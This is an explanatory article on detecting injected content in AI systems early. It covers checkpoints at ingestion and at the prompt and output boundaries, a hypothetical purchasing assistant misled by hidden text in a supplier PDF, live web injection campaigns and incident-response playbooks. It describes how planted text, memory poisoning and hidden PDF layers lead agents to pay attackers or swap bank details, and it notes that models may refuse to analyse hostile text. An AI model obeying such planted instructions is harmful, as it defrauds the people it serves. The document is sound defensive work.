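# Detecting injected content in AI systems before damage accumulates

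## What injected content is and where it can be caught

Injected content is text or data that an attacker plants where an AI system will read it, to change what the system does. It can be in a web page, an email, a PDF, a search result, or a note the system saved for itself a month ago. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or run malware, because the system reads the text during its normal work and acts on it with its own legitimate permissions. The attack can therefore happen without triggering the signals security teams usually watch, such as failed logins, virus alerts and odd network traffic.

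In a harmless example from *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The printed page held five questions and an optional challenge. In one version of the file, both assistants also solved a sixth problem, which Howard had hidden in the PDF so that software extracting the text would pick it up but a person looking at the page would not see it. Howard reports that the assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the problem anyway.

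### Why a model can obey what it was only meant to process

Software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any material the task needs into one long sequence of text, then splits it into small units called tokens. The language model continues this sequence one token at a time. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C stresses that the model only predicts the next token and that nothing in this process separates data from instructions.

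Databases had a problem that looks similar, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that it can never interpret a value as a command. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls the weakness in language models a similar flaw. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix is on its way, and a language model has no separate slot for data. David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, an older computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but on this view a language model is "inherently confusable".

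Developers wrap each part of a model's input in role tags that mark it as system prompt, user message or tool output, and they train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how these tags affect the model's internal activations. They trained probes, small classifiers that read those activations, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they applied the probes to real users' messages wrapped in the tool-output tag, the way the text sounded affected the results more than the tag did. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and the tool role at most 20 per cent.

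Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file by planting a command in a web page, the success rate was 2 per cent when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 per cent when it registered most strongly.

Crude attacks now mostly fail. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a plain fake user command in a web page succeeded in at most 2 per cent of trials against every model but one, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. They attribute this resistance to memorised attack patterns. If they are right, a newly worded attack could still work. They also say better training might build a boundary that survives inside the model, while David C doubts that the vulnerability will ever be fully fixed. Both advise anyone running such a system today to assume that some planted text will succeed.

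### Agents, document stores and memory

A chatbot influenced by planted text can mislead its user, and an agent can also take actions. NIST defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for instance, by calling a function with inputs the model has chosen), and feeds the result into the next prompt. These functions are the agent's tools, and they might search the web, send email, run code or change a database record. The text a tool returns, called tool output, joins the same sequence as the rest of the model's input.

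Many business systems also have a document store. Software splits the company's documents into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, the software finds the passages that best match it and adds them to the prompt. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some agents also have persistent memory, which consists of notes that the agent writes in one session and the software loads in later ones.

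An attacker can inject content through any of these parts. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read for its task, and the user is often the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve them for interview.

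Poisoning means planting injected content in something that a system stores for later use: a document index, an agent's memory or the data used to train a model. It overlaps with indirect prompt injection. A hidden command in a PDF is poisoning once the PDF is in the index, and indirect prompt injection when a model reads it. But poison doesn't have to contain a command. A false statement, such as a wrong account number in a convincing letter, can steer the answer to one question, and a search for suspicious instructions won't find it. Storage also makes an attack last. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* follows a planted forum post from the index to the theft of data. The attacker doesn't have to do anything more to keep the attack going, because new questions can trigger it as long as the post stays in the index.

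*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) lists six places where an agent can encounter injected content: skills (packaged instructions the agent can load), tool descriptions, observations the agent makes while working, its memory, existing files, and files the attacker creates.

### Three checkpoints

Injected content has to pass through the system to have any effect, however it arrives, so a defender can place checks along the way. Three positions matter, and a check at each one can use information that is unavailable at the other two.

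An ingestion point is any place where the system takes in outside data and stores it for later use. A check here can examine the complete original file, including its layout and invisible layers, as well as the account that delivered it and the time it arrived. Much of this information is lost once the software reduces the file to passages of plain text. The check can also be thorough because no user is waiting for an answer. However, nobody knows at this stage which questions will retrieve a passage or what other content will appear with it. The check also misses content that is never stored, such as a web page that an agent opens during a task and then discards.

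The prompt boundary is where software assembles text from all sources and passes it to the model. A check here can examine all of this text, stored or not, alongside the user's request. If the system has kept records, it can still identify where each passage came from. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends verifying the origin of retrieved documents, comparing digital fingerprints of the passages to detect unexpected changes, and recording where the outside text appears in the final prompt, because text at the very end is most likely to influence the model. A check at this point cannot show what the model will do with the text.

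The effect of injected content on the model becomes visible only at the output boundary, where the model has produced an answer or proposed an action that has not yet taken effect. A check here does not depend on recognising the attacker's wording, which may be new. *Blocking at the Boundary* explains that this check matters because an attacker who can only plant content cannot call the agent's tools directly, so any consequential effect has to appear first as an action the agent proposes. However, the check comes late. The content may already have been in the index for months, and a false sentence in an answer can do damage through the person who believes it, even without a tool call.

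Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, divides the path differently, into input, processing and output. "Input" there means the user's own request, and "processing" roughly matches the prompt boundary. The scheme has no separate checkpoint for documents on their way into storage. Bahmad's main example still shows the danger of leaving the knowledge base untested. A team thoroughly tests a support bot's chat box and scans its answers for leaked credentials and personal data. An attacker with write access to the knowledge base then adds a document containing a hidden directive. When the next user asks an ordinary question, the software retrieves the document and the model follows the directive.

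### A purchasing assistant reads a price list

The purchasing department of a hypothetical mid-sized manufacturer uses an AI assistant. The assistant indexes the PDFs that suppliers upload to a portal, reads the department's email, and drafts changes to suppliers' payment details for a clerk to approve. This setup has a known danger. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, includes a case in which hidden text in an invoice makes a financial assistant replace a vendor's bank account with the attacker's.

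On day 0, an attacker who has obtained a supplier's upload link submits a price list in that supplier's name. The file displays as four pages of valves and prices, but each page also contains text that no viewer displays. This text says that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and tells any AI system reading the page to use that number in its answers and to update the payment record at the next opportunity. Files like this are easy to produce. The test set in *CrackedPDFs* (2026) pairs harmless PDFs with copies that have hidden text on every page, either beyond the page's edge or in invisible, white or tiny type. The portal's virus scanner passes the price list because the file contains no malware.

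Minutes later the indexing software extracts the text, cuts it into passages and stores them in an index. The first checkpoint is between extraction and indexing. This is the last point at which a program can easily compare what a person would see on the page with what the model will read, because the index stores the price of a valve and the attacker's command as the same kind of plain text.

Nothing happens until day 9, when a buyer asks how soon the supplier can deliver a certain valve. The software retrieves three passages, one of which contains the hidden text. The second checkpoint comes here, before the prompt goes to the model. A check could flag that a question about delivery times has retrieved a paragraph about bank accounts, addressed to AI systems. Without a check, the model gives the correct delivery time and the buyer moves on. Inspecting that answer would have revealed nothing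 wrong, although the attack had already reached the model.

The assistant produces its first altered answer on day 16, when a clerk asks which account the supplier uses. It gives the attacker's account number and cites the price list as its source. The third checkpoint comes before the clerk sees this reply. The reply is polite and correctly formatted, and it leaks no secrets, so only a comparison with the account already on file would reveal the problem.

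On day 20 the real supplier emails a reminder about an unpaid invoice. The assistant reads it, retrieves the price list again, and drafts a change to the payment details. Checks at the output boundary can now examine something more concrete, a proposed action that names the supplier, the old account and the new one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection as the first phase of a longer attack, but adds that this phase may be enough when the injected instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. That may be the case here, since drafting payment changes is this assistant's job. The clerk must still approve the change, but *A2AS* cautions that employees cannot guarantee that they will verify invoice details at scale.

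Detection delay is the time between the arrival of injected content and the first alarm about it. If the first alarm comes when the payment change is drafted, the delay is 20 days, and one clerk already has the wrong account number by then. An alarm at indexing would have reduced the delay to a few minutes.

### Hidden text on live websites

Planted text is already on the open web, though much of it is not criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl, which confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 120,000. The search used 3,963 known phrases, so it missed injections worded differently. Two further sources brought the total to about 15,400. Roughly 4,000 of these were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse and 3,000 to unmask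 bots, while only 13 were meant to extract secrets. About 70 per cent were in parts of a page that browsers never display. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 per cent, for smaller models reading plain text, and dropped to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when the page's structure was left in place. The purchasing assistant is at greater risk because it reads plain text extracted from PDFs.

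Some of the planted text is plainly meant for theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, documents two live campaigns, which Mascellino (2026) also covered in *Infosecurity Magazine*. In the first, a website posed as the documentation for a piece of Python software. It contained instructions, placed off-screen and in metadata meant for search engines, for AI agents to clear an error by buying a $3 licence key. The same attacker had ten repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that led to similar websites. The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden instructions for models to rank the fake address first.

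Zscaler then tested both sites on its own agent in a sealed environment, running it with 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of them, two Llama models and two Gemini models. Two others classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but none did so when the genuine site was available for comparison, which supports checking the purchasing assistant's answers against the account on file. It is less clear whether any real agent has paid, because the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the website asked for.

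The low price may have been deliberate. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that sums of one to five dollars may be small enough to avoid fraud alerts and fit within the spending limits companies typically set for their agents.

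## How early detection differs from a breach response playbook

Most security teams have plans for attacks, and many set them out as response playbooks, which are written steps that staff follow once they have recognised an incident. Early detection helps staff recognise the incident sooner. A company needs both, because staff need an alarm to know when to start the playbook and a plan for responding to that alarm. Even a company with an excellent playbook can leave a poisoned document in its index for weeks if nothing alerts staff to the problem. For example, a three-dollar payment within an agent's spending limit gives nobody a reason to investigate.

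### The NIST incident response cycle

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision of NIST's Special Publication 800-61, divides incident response work into six functions. In Govern, Identify and Protect, an organisation prepares by setting its policy, working out its risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself, in which staff find and analyse possible attacks, act on them and restore whatever the attackers affected. Staff apply lessons from each function to the others, often as soon as they learn them. The 2012 revision had a simpler cycle of four phases. Incidents were rarer then and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

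A response plan starts only after staff analyse suspicious events and declare an incident, which they do when the events meet criteria the organisation has set. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policy. By that definition, the poisoned price list in the purchasing example is arguably an incident within minutes of its upload, because the index now holds a false account number. But the response plan does not start, because nobody knows about the incident and so it has not been declared.

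Early detection therefore belongs in the Detect function of the NIST cycle, and Nelson and colleagues ask for it. They warn that the signs of an incident may be more obvious later in an attack, when its impact and scope may also be much larger. Their monitoring advice covers networks, buildings, staff activity, service providers, and computers with their software and data. The detailed recommendations address problems such as malware, phishing, data leaks, misused credentials and missing patches. They deliberately left out technical procedures because these change too often and vary too much for a single publication.

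Each company has to write its own breach response playbook, usually with ransomware or a hijacked account in mind. These playbooks tend to assume that an attack is a recognisable event, that it leaves evidence in familiar places, that there is a machine or account to isolate, and that there is a flaw to patch.

### Four assumptions and a three-week injection

*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance article, describes a scenario that tests all four. A company discovers that attackers have been exploiting a prompt injection against its live AI assistant for three weeks. The authors, who work for Deloitte in Italy, write that very few security organisations have a documented response to this, while most have mature playbooks for ransomware, email fraud and cloud account takeover, but they cite no survey for the comparison.

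A breach response playbook starts from a recognisable event, such as ransomware locking files. When an attacker manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network records another successful request to the service (status code 200). The harm is in the meaning of the text, so in the scenario, three weeks of such requests could pass before anyone had cause to look.

Investigators are used to collecting system logs and disk images. For injected content, they also need the prompts, retrieved passages, answers and tool calls, which exist only if someone set the system to record them. Re-running the attack, a standard technique, is less reliable here because a model may obey a malicious prompt in one session and ignore it in the next. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore advise investigators to rely mainly on reconstructing events from the logs. An injection that works once in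 twenty attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten clean re-runs prove little. A commercial model asked to help analyse the hostile text may refuse because of its safety training, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend arranging access in advance to an alternative, such as an open-weight model in an isolated environment.

Nelson and colleagues list containment measures such as quarantining malware, moving an infected computer to a separate network, stopping an infected container and disabling breached accounts. In the purchasing example, there is no machine or account to isolate, because the server is healthy and the clerk's account hasn't been breached. The team could revoke the supplier's upload link, but the price list would still be in the index, so they need to isolate a passage of text and any copies of it. Shutting down the whole assistant would stop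 the harm but disrupt everyone who relies on it, which is why Meghnagi and colleagues want teams to be able to cut off one connector within minutes. They also want investigators to ask what the compromised session could reach, as well as what the attacker did.

Recovery from most software vulnerabilities ends with a patch, but no patch removes a model's tendency to follow planted text. The article lists partial remedies: a firmer system prompt, revised filters, fewer permissions, further training or a newer model. Any of these can change the assistant's behaviour in unrelated tasks, so the team has to re-run a full set of tests after each one. Even then, a reworded injection may succeed, so monitoring has to continue after the incident closes.

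A company can prepare for much of a breach response by recording the right data, building an off switch for each connector and keeping a test suite ready. An attack that nobody notices is a harder problem, because improving the response playbook only helps once somebody has detected it.

### The prompt injection playbook, step by step

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts the NIST cycle to AI systems. The coalition is an open project under the standards body OASIS, and its framework includes six sample playbooks written in CACAO, a format that allows software as well as people to carry out the steps. One of them deals with prompt injection through several channels:

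1. A program called a prompt sanitizer scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for "known adversarial templates", meaning wording from earlier attacks.
2. The workflow branches on whether the scan found an injection. If the answer is no, the workflow ends.
3. If the answer is yes, the workflow identifies the channel. For user input, it suspends the session and asks a person to review the prompt history. For web content, it applies stricter validation to the retrieved documents, ranks them again or removes content from them. For a malicious agent configuration, it takes the agent offline and starts a security review.
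4. It sends an alert, with the trace, to the security operations centre, the team that monitors for attacks.
5. It records the incident in a register and ends.

The later steps can deal only with injections that the scan recognises, however well the team has rehearsed those steps. If the scan recognises 60 of every 100 injections, the other 40 take the "no" branch, which bypasses both the alert and the register. This workflow therefore leaves no record of them for an analyst to revisit.

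A scan for known templates is also a weak choice for such an important position. Ye and colleagues found that models already resist most crude attacks, so attacks that still work are likely to have unfamiliar wording. The Coalition for Secure AI's own framework summarises a case study in which researchers attacked ChatGPT through the same three channels, using harmless-looking instructions designed to avoid safety filters. In one test, hidden instructions made a custom agent persistently recommend one brand of shoes. A template scan would catch this only if its list already included the wording.

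Repeating the scan doesn't help much either, because the same text gets the same result unless somebody updates the list between scans. Suppose the hidden text in the purchasing example gives only the false bank details, with no command to an AI system. The scan passes it on day 9, when the software first retrieves it, and again on days 16 and 20.

The rest of the framework gives broader advice on detection, including classifiers built on language models, checks for similarity in meaning, alerts on unusual token use, user feedback and human review of a sample of high-risk operations. The sample playbook includes none of these, but a team could easily add some to the "no" branch, for instance by logging every result and sending a random sample to a reviewer.

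### Playbooks that begin with monitoring

Three of the other sample playbooks from the Coalition for Secure AI cover memory and retrieval. They include checks for unusual content or behaviour as well as signs of known attacks.

The memory playbook responds to MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user with no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker asks innocent-looking questions that lead the agent to store misleading reasoning in its memory. The agent later retrieves that reasoning when another user asks about a particular patient or product. The playbook calls for continuously analysing new memory entries for shifts in meaning, duplicates and "bridging" steps, which connect a normal question to the attacker's conclusion. This can raise an alarm when the agent writes the entry, before the victim has asked anything.

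A second playbook covers Poison-RAG, an attack on recommendation systems through the tags that describe each item. Its defense is to check new tags for meanings that don't fit and for their likely effect on what people see. This check also happens early, but it only covers tags. It could miss the attacker's text in the purchasing assistant's price list, because that text is in the body of the document and the tags could be accurate.

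In an AgentPoison attack, a trigger in the user's query brings up a poisoned record. The playbook for this attack includes monitoring both memory updates and what each query retrieves, which gives defenders more than one chance to catch the same record. An entry that looks normal when it arrives may stand out a week later because it keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions. The playbooks for memory and tags cover only new entries, so an entry that passes may never be checked again.

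All three playbooks still stop when the answer is "no". Continuous monitoring runs the workflow again for the next entry or query, which improves on a list of old phrases, but each playbook still relies on a single detector to raise the alarm.

These playbooks are useful once an alarm exists, and the company in the three-week scenario would be far better off with them. Responders take suspect records out of use before anyone deletes them, which limits the harm while keeping the evidence. Analysts receive the memory snapshot, the retrieval traces or the suspected chain of queries, and someone must examine the content before the clean-up. Responders then delete or relabel memory entries, rebuild the index and, where necessary, reset the agent. Under the framework, teams also make forensic copies before containment, including a copy of the vector database that holds the index.

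The four playbooks for prompt injection, memory and retrieval have no separate step for finding the answers that the injected content has already altered, or the people who relied on them. The one sample playbook for a conventional cloud breach includes steps for working out how much data the attacker took and for notifying regulators and customers. Analysts could use the traces to find the altered answers and the people affected, but the amount of work depends on how late the alarm came.

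### The cost of each day's delay

If the software retrieves a poisoned document 40 times a day, and a person or agent acts on one in twenty of the resulting answers, the document affects two decisions a day until somebody removes it. Over the three weeks of the scenario, that adds up to 42 decisions.

The table shows the result for different detection delays if the team removes the document as soon as the alarm sounds. In the last column, one retrieval in a hundred is assumed to leave a copy of the false information in a saved note or summary.

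| First alarm | Retrievals | Decisions affected | Expected copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before indexing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 day | 40 | 2 | 0.4 |
| After 7 days | 280 | 14 | 2.8 |
| After 21 days | 840 | 42 | 8.4 |

If the team needs another day after the alarm to find and remove the document, two more decisions go wrong. Better tools and rehearsals might cut that day to an hour, which would prevent at most two bad decisions. Moving the first alarm from day 21 to day 1 would prevent 40. When damage builds up at a steady rate, a company with a three-week detection delay therefore gains much more from detecting earlier than from responding faster.

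Real damage is less regular. The purchasing assistant didn't retrieve the price list until day 9, so an alarm at any time in the first week would have been as good as one at ingestion. Some decisions also do more damage than others. One payment to the attacker's account could outweigh 41 wrong delivery dates. If that payment is the first decision, an alarm after one day is too late, because only a check that runs before the content takes effect can prevent the first loss.

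### Why the clean-up grows too

After 21 days, investigators with logs know that the software retrieved the document 840 times, but they don't know which 42 answers somebody acted on. To find out, they have to check all 840 answers and contact the people who received them, some of whom will have forgotten what they did with the information. After one day, they have 40 answers to check, and the people involved probably remember them.

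Copies make this harder. Suppose the purchasing assistant saves a note about the supplier after answering the clerk on day 16. The note repeats the attacker's account number but words the rest differently, and it appears to be the assistant's own work. Deleting the price list leaves the note in place, and a search for the original sentence won't find it. The assistant might later use the note in a monthly summary that another agent reads. At the rate assumed in the table, there is a two-in-three chance that no copy exists after the first day. After three weeks there are about eight, not counting copies of copies.

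Published evidence gives some support for this concern but doesn't include a measured rate of spread. The Coalition for Secure AI's summary of the MINJA research notes that injected memories persist across sessions, that users and developers can't see them without dedicated monitoring, and that the malicious reasoning may spread through shared memory and tools. Standard evaluations can miss a dormant entry because it has no visible effect until someone asks the question that retrieves it. A team could therefore test its cleaned system, get normal answers and still have poisoned notes in storage.

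Backups become less useful over the same period. Nelson and colleagues include restoring from clean backups among the usual recovery measures and tell staff to check them for signs of compromise first. A company that keeps nightly copies of its index for two weeks has no clean copy left on day 21. It can remove the poisoned document and rebuild the index from the remaining sources, but that doesn't repair the agent's memory or the summaries. If staff search only superficially for other affected systems, they may underestimate the incident and let it continue in those systems indefinitely.

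### Missed signals in the Binance theft

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is an example of lost time for which dates are available. Published accounts of the company's investigation describe malware, stolen credentials and a hijacked internal AI tool. They don't describe text planted for a model to read, so the case illustrates timing rather than injected content. The timeline comes from Binance itself. Bulusu (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, that the company had since engaged Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its security.

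The first signal came in June, when a Binance engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). This was a textbook response to an infected machine, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer worked on and with whom. They then approached another engineer with a fake job offer.

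In *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, Greig (2026) reports that the engineer downloaded a coding test containing malware, which infected the device in September. Binance's security software on the device missed it, and the attackers removed traces of their entry. On 20 October, they used the engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. The theft followed nine days later. According to Greig, the large transfers themselves triggered the alert that finally prompted an investigation.

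By then Binance had to respond very fast. The first transfers took almost $400 million. Binance began to investigate, but another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left the platform, and the total reached $6.34 billion, so about 94 per cent of the loss came after the first transfers. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out special procedures for revoking access during the attack. The damage arithmetic assumes a steady rate of loss, which doesn't fit a theft like this, where a company can lose more money in minutes of response time than in weeks of undetected access. A rehearsed procedure could have reduced the loss on 29 October, and an alarm on 20 October would have given Binance nine days to use it before any money moved.

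## Listing the entry points and recording what crosses them

To detect injected content early, the team has to prepare by identifying every route by which outside text can reach the model and recording what arrives.

### Building the inventory

A team can start its list of entry points by working backwards from the prompt. It takes a few dozen prompts that the software has assembled and traces each piece of text to its source. It then adds the entry points that leave no text in the prompt, such as training data.

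The team also needs to sort the agent's tools. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) calls a tool a source if its output may contain text an attacker controls, and a sink if using it can affect security. A tool that reads email is a source, and one that sends email is a sink. A tool that loads saved memories is also a source, since the agent may have written those memories after reading a hostile page.

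For each entry point, the team writes down who can put text there, whether the text stays after the task ends, and which actions it could influence. The table shows this for the purchasing assistant, with some extra connections added.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | Does it persist? | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier uploads | Anyone with an upload link | Yes, in the index | Answers and payment drafts |
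| Crawled web pages | Site owners and anyone who can post there | Only if indexed | Answers |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Yes, in the mailbox | Answers and payment drafts |
| Shared drives | Staff, contractors and guests with editing rights | Yes | Answers and payment drafts |
| Tool outputs | Whoever supplies the tool's data | Only if saved | Later steps in the task |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | Until the next update | Which tool the model chooses, and how it uses it |
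| Other agents' messages | Anyone who can influence the sending agent | Only if saved | Any task that reads them |
| Memory | The assistant, drawing on anything it has read | Yes, across sessions | Any task that loads it |
| Configuration files | Developers, and the assistant if it has write access | Yes | Every task |
| Training data | Data suppliers, and users whose chats the company reuses | Yes, in the model itself | Every task |

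The second column should name people rather than systems, because outsiders can add content to a system the company runs, as when they send invitations to its calendar. Monitoring data is easy to overlook for the same reason. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an attack on agents that run IT systems. Crafted requests left misleading text in the monitoring data, and the agents read it and compromised their own servers.

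For the last column, the team should follow the rule of thumb in Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* and assume that an attacker with a prompt injection can achieve anything the agent could do for a user. If the assistant reads a web page in a task with no payment tool, the page can distort an answer but can't change an account number, unless the assistant saves something from the page for a later task.

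The team should check supplier uploads and email first, because outsiders can write to them, the text persists, and it can reach payments. The inventory goes out of date whenever somebody connects a new tool, so the team should add a row before switching the connection on. Third-party components need their own list. TechInformed reports that government agencies recommend a software bill of materials, a detailed inventory of components, for agent systems.

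### Attaching a provenance label

A provenance label stays with a piece of content and records where it came from and how far the system trusts it. For the price list, it might give the portal, the upload link, the time of arrival and the trust level "external". Many schemes add a second label for confidentiality, so that software can stop private data from leaving the system as well as prevent hostile text from triggering actions. Ordinary development tools now offer such labels. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced a feature of its Agent Framework that gives every piece of content both labels and carries them through tool calls automatically.

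The software should set the label from the channel the content came through and ignore any claims in the content about its source or reliability. Otherwise an attacker can gain trust by writing "verified by the finance department" in a PDF. Shah and Kathrotia cite a replay study in which one such line defeated a naive provenance check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. In the purchasing example, the upload link did belong to the supplier, so a "trusted supplier" label would have helped the attacker, while "external" would have been correct whoever held the link.

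*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses six trust levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. "Trusted tool" means only that the reply came from that tool. If the tool fetched a web page, its output counts as external.

### Keeping the label through splitting, embedding and summarising

A label is easiest to keep when software splits a file. When the indexing software cuts the price list into passages, it copies the label to each one and adds the file's identifier and the passage's position.

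The software then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and makes it searchable. The embedding can't hold a label, so the software has to store the label in a separate field and read it back when it retrieves the passage. Cai and colleagues' system does the same for agent memory, saving the label with each item and restoring it on retrieval, even days later in a different session.

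Summarising is harder because a model writes new text from several sources. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a claim in a summary gets no more trust than the least trusted source supporting it, unless the system has recorded a specific approval. A simpler rule gives the whole summary the label of its least trusted source, but then a monthly report drawn from 200 internal records can become untrusted because of one supplier upload. If software blocks actions based on untrusted text, staff will soon want to switch the labels off. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the source of each claim.

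Without such a rule, the record of the source is usually lost. Xu and colleagues give the example of a web page that tells an agent to resume a certain workflow in future. The agent saves a note describing this as the user's own workflow, and the note contains nothing that a filter would find suspicious.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models save claims to memory in a form that implies too much authority. They combined seven sets of memory-writing instructions with seven models and tested each combination on 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but the user had stated it in one and never endorsed it in the other. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model gave too much authority to some of the unendorsed claims it saved. The remaining combination avoided this error only because it saved no unendorsed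 claims. The models saved 26 per cent of the unendorsed claims, and about two-thirds of those saved gained authority.

Asking the model to mention the source in its notes helps, but not enough. When Zhan and colleagues forced models to save the claim, this instruction cut the error rate from 55.8 to 9.9 per cent. Separate labels did better, reducing unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero in a test of the full process. The agent completed only about 40 per cent of legitimate tasks, with or without the labels.

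Missing and false labels cause different problems. Xu and colleagues treat a missing label as "unknown" and block risky actions that depend on it. When they removed 20 per cent of the provenance data, no unauthorised action got through, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81 per cent. When they instead forged 10 per cent of the user confirmations, about 9 per cent of attacks succeeded. A team can therefore introduce labels gradually, as long as only the platform can write them.

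Labels can also miss influence that leaves no copied text. In one of Cai and colleagues' test cases, a poisoned search result says that agents must submit their findings to an outside address before running any code, and the agent then sends its research there. A label that follows copied wording won't connect the search result to that action, because the result changed which tool the agent used, while the data it sent came from elsewhere. The log should therefore list everything in the prompt when the agent acted, including passages that seem unrelated to the action.

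### The minimum record

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve attributes for monitoring AI systems. Eight are essential for finding injected content: the time, the identity behind the action, the prompt, the output, the model version, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and a trace identifier. The other four (token use, response time, confidence and drift) can reveal unusual behaviour but can't locate a planted passage.

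The coalition's table has no entry for memory writes. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page in the security foundation's AI Exchange, recommends logging each write's source, who or what made it, the time, the store, and a summary or hash of the content. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. For tool calls, OWASP recommends logging the tool's name, the arguments, and whether a person approved the call.

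A trace links these entries for one task. The table shows the purchasing assistant's trace for day 20, when it read the supplier's reminder and drafted the payment change. In this version, it also saves a note.

| Field | Entry for day 20 | Question that has no answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | T-2041, on every entry | Which email and passages belong to this draft? |
| Time | 09:14:06 | What had the assistant read before it acted? |
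| Identity | Assistant's account, acting for the purchasing team | Whose permissions did it use? |
| Model version | Model and system prompt versions | Did a recent update change its behaviour? |
| Prompt | Full text, including the reminder and three passages | What exactly did the model read? |
| Retrieved documents | Price list, page 2, passage 7; label "external" | Which file supplied the account number? |
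| Output | Message asking the clerk to approve the change | What did the clerk see? |
| Tool call and arguments | Payment draft with old and new accounts; awaiting approval | Where would the money have gone? |
| Memory write | Note 31, "supplier has changed banks", from passage 7 | Where else is the false information now? |

The trace identifier covers only this task. The upload on day 0 has a separate record, and the identifiers of the file and its passages link that record to the trace. Note 31 needs the same kind of link, or an investigator who finds the note in December won't know that it came from the price list.

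Shah and Kathrotia tested how much these links between pieces of content help. They built software that records content and permissions as they move through an agent, and ran it on 120 normal tasks and 120 with deliberate faults, including injected content and lost source labels. With the full record, their method found the step that caused the fault in 98.3 per cent of the faulty runs. That fell to 48.3 per cent without the links, and to 16.7 per cent with only a log of tool calls. They designed both the faults and the record, so the full record may do less well against faults nobody anticipated.

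Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) searched the same events for safety-check decisions, first as structured records and then as plain text. Every result from the structured records was relevant, compared with only about one in 77 from the plain text.

Many companies collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that Meghnagi and colleagues also suggest. A team should check what its installation saves, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes recording the input messages optional. A trace can therefore show how many tokens the model read without showing any of the text.

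### Outputs that nobody can reproduce

The Coalition for Secure AI advises preserving the raw output because re-running a prompt may not reproduce the answer. If the company saved only the clerk's question from day 16 and the retrieved passages, a later run might give the correct account number, and nobody could prove what the clerk had read.

### Personal data and retention

Prompts contain customers' names, staff emails and bank details, so a complete log is worth stealing. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend treating it as an archive of sensitive data, with strict access controls, a time limit and masking where feasible. But masking can remove evidence. If the logging software blanks out every account number, the purchasing assistant's trace no longer shows the one detail the attacker changed.

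A keyed hash is a useful compromise. It is a fingerprint computed with a secret key, so an outsider can't identify the original by hashing likely guesses. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. If the software standardizes the format of account numbers before hashing them, an analyst can find every answer containing the attacker's number without seeing anyone else's.

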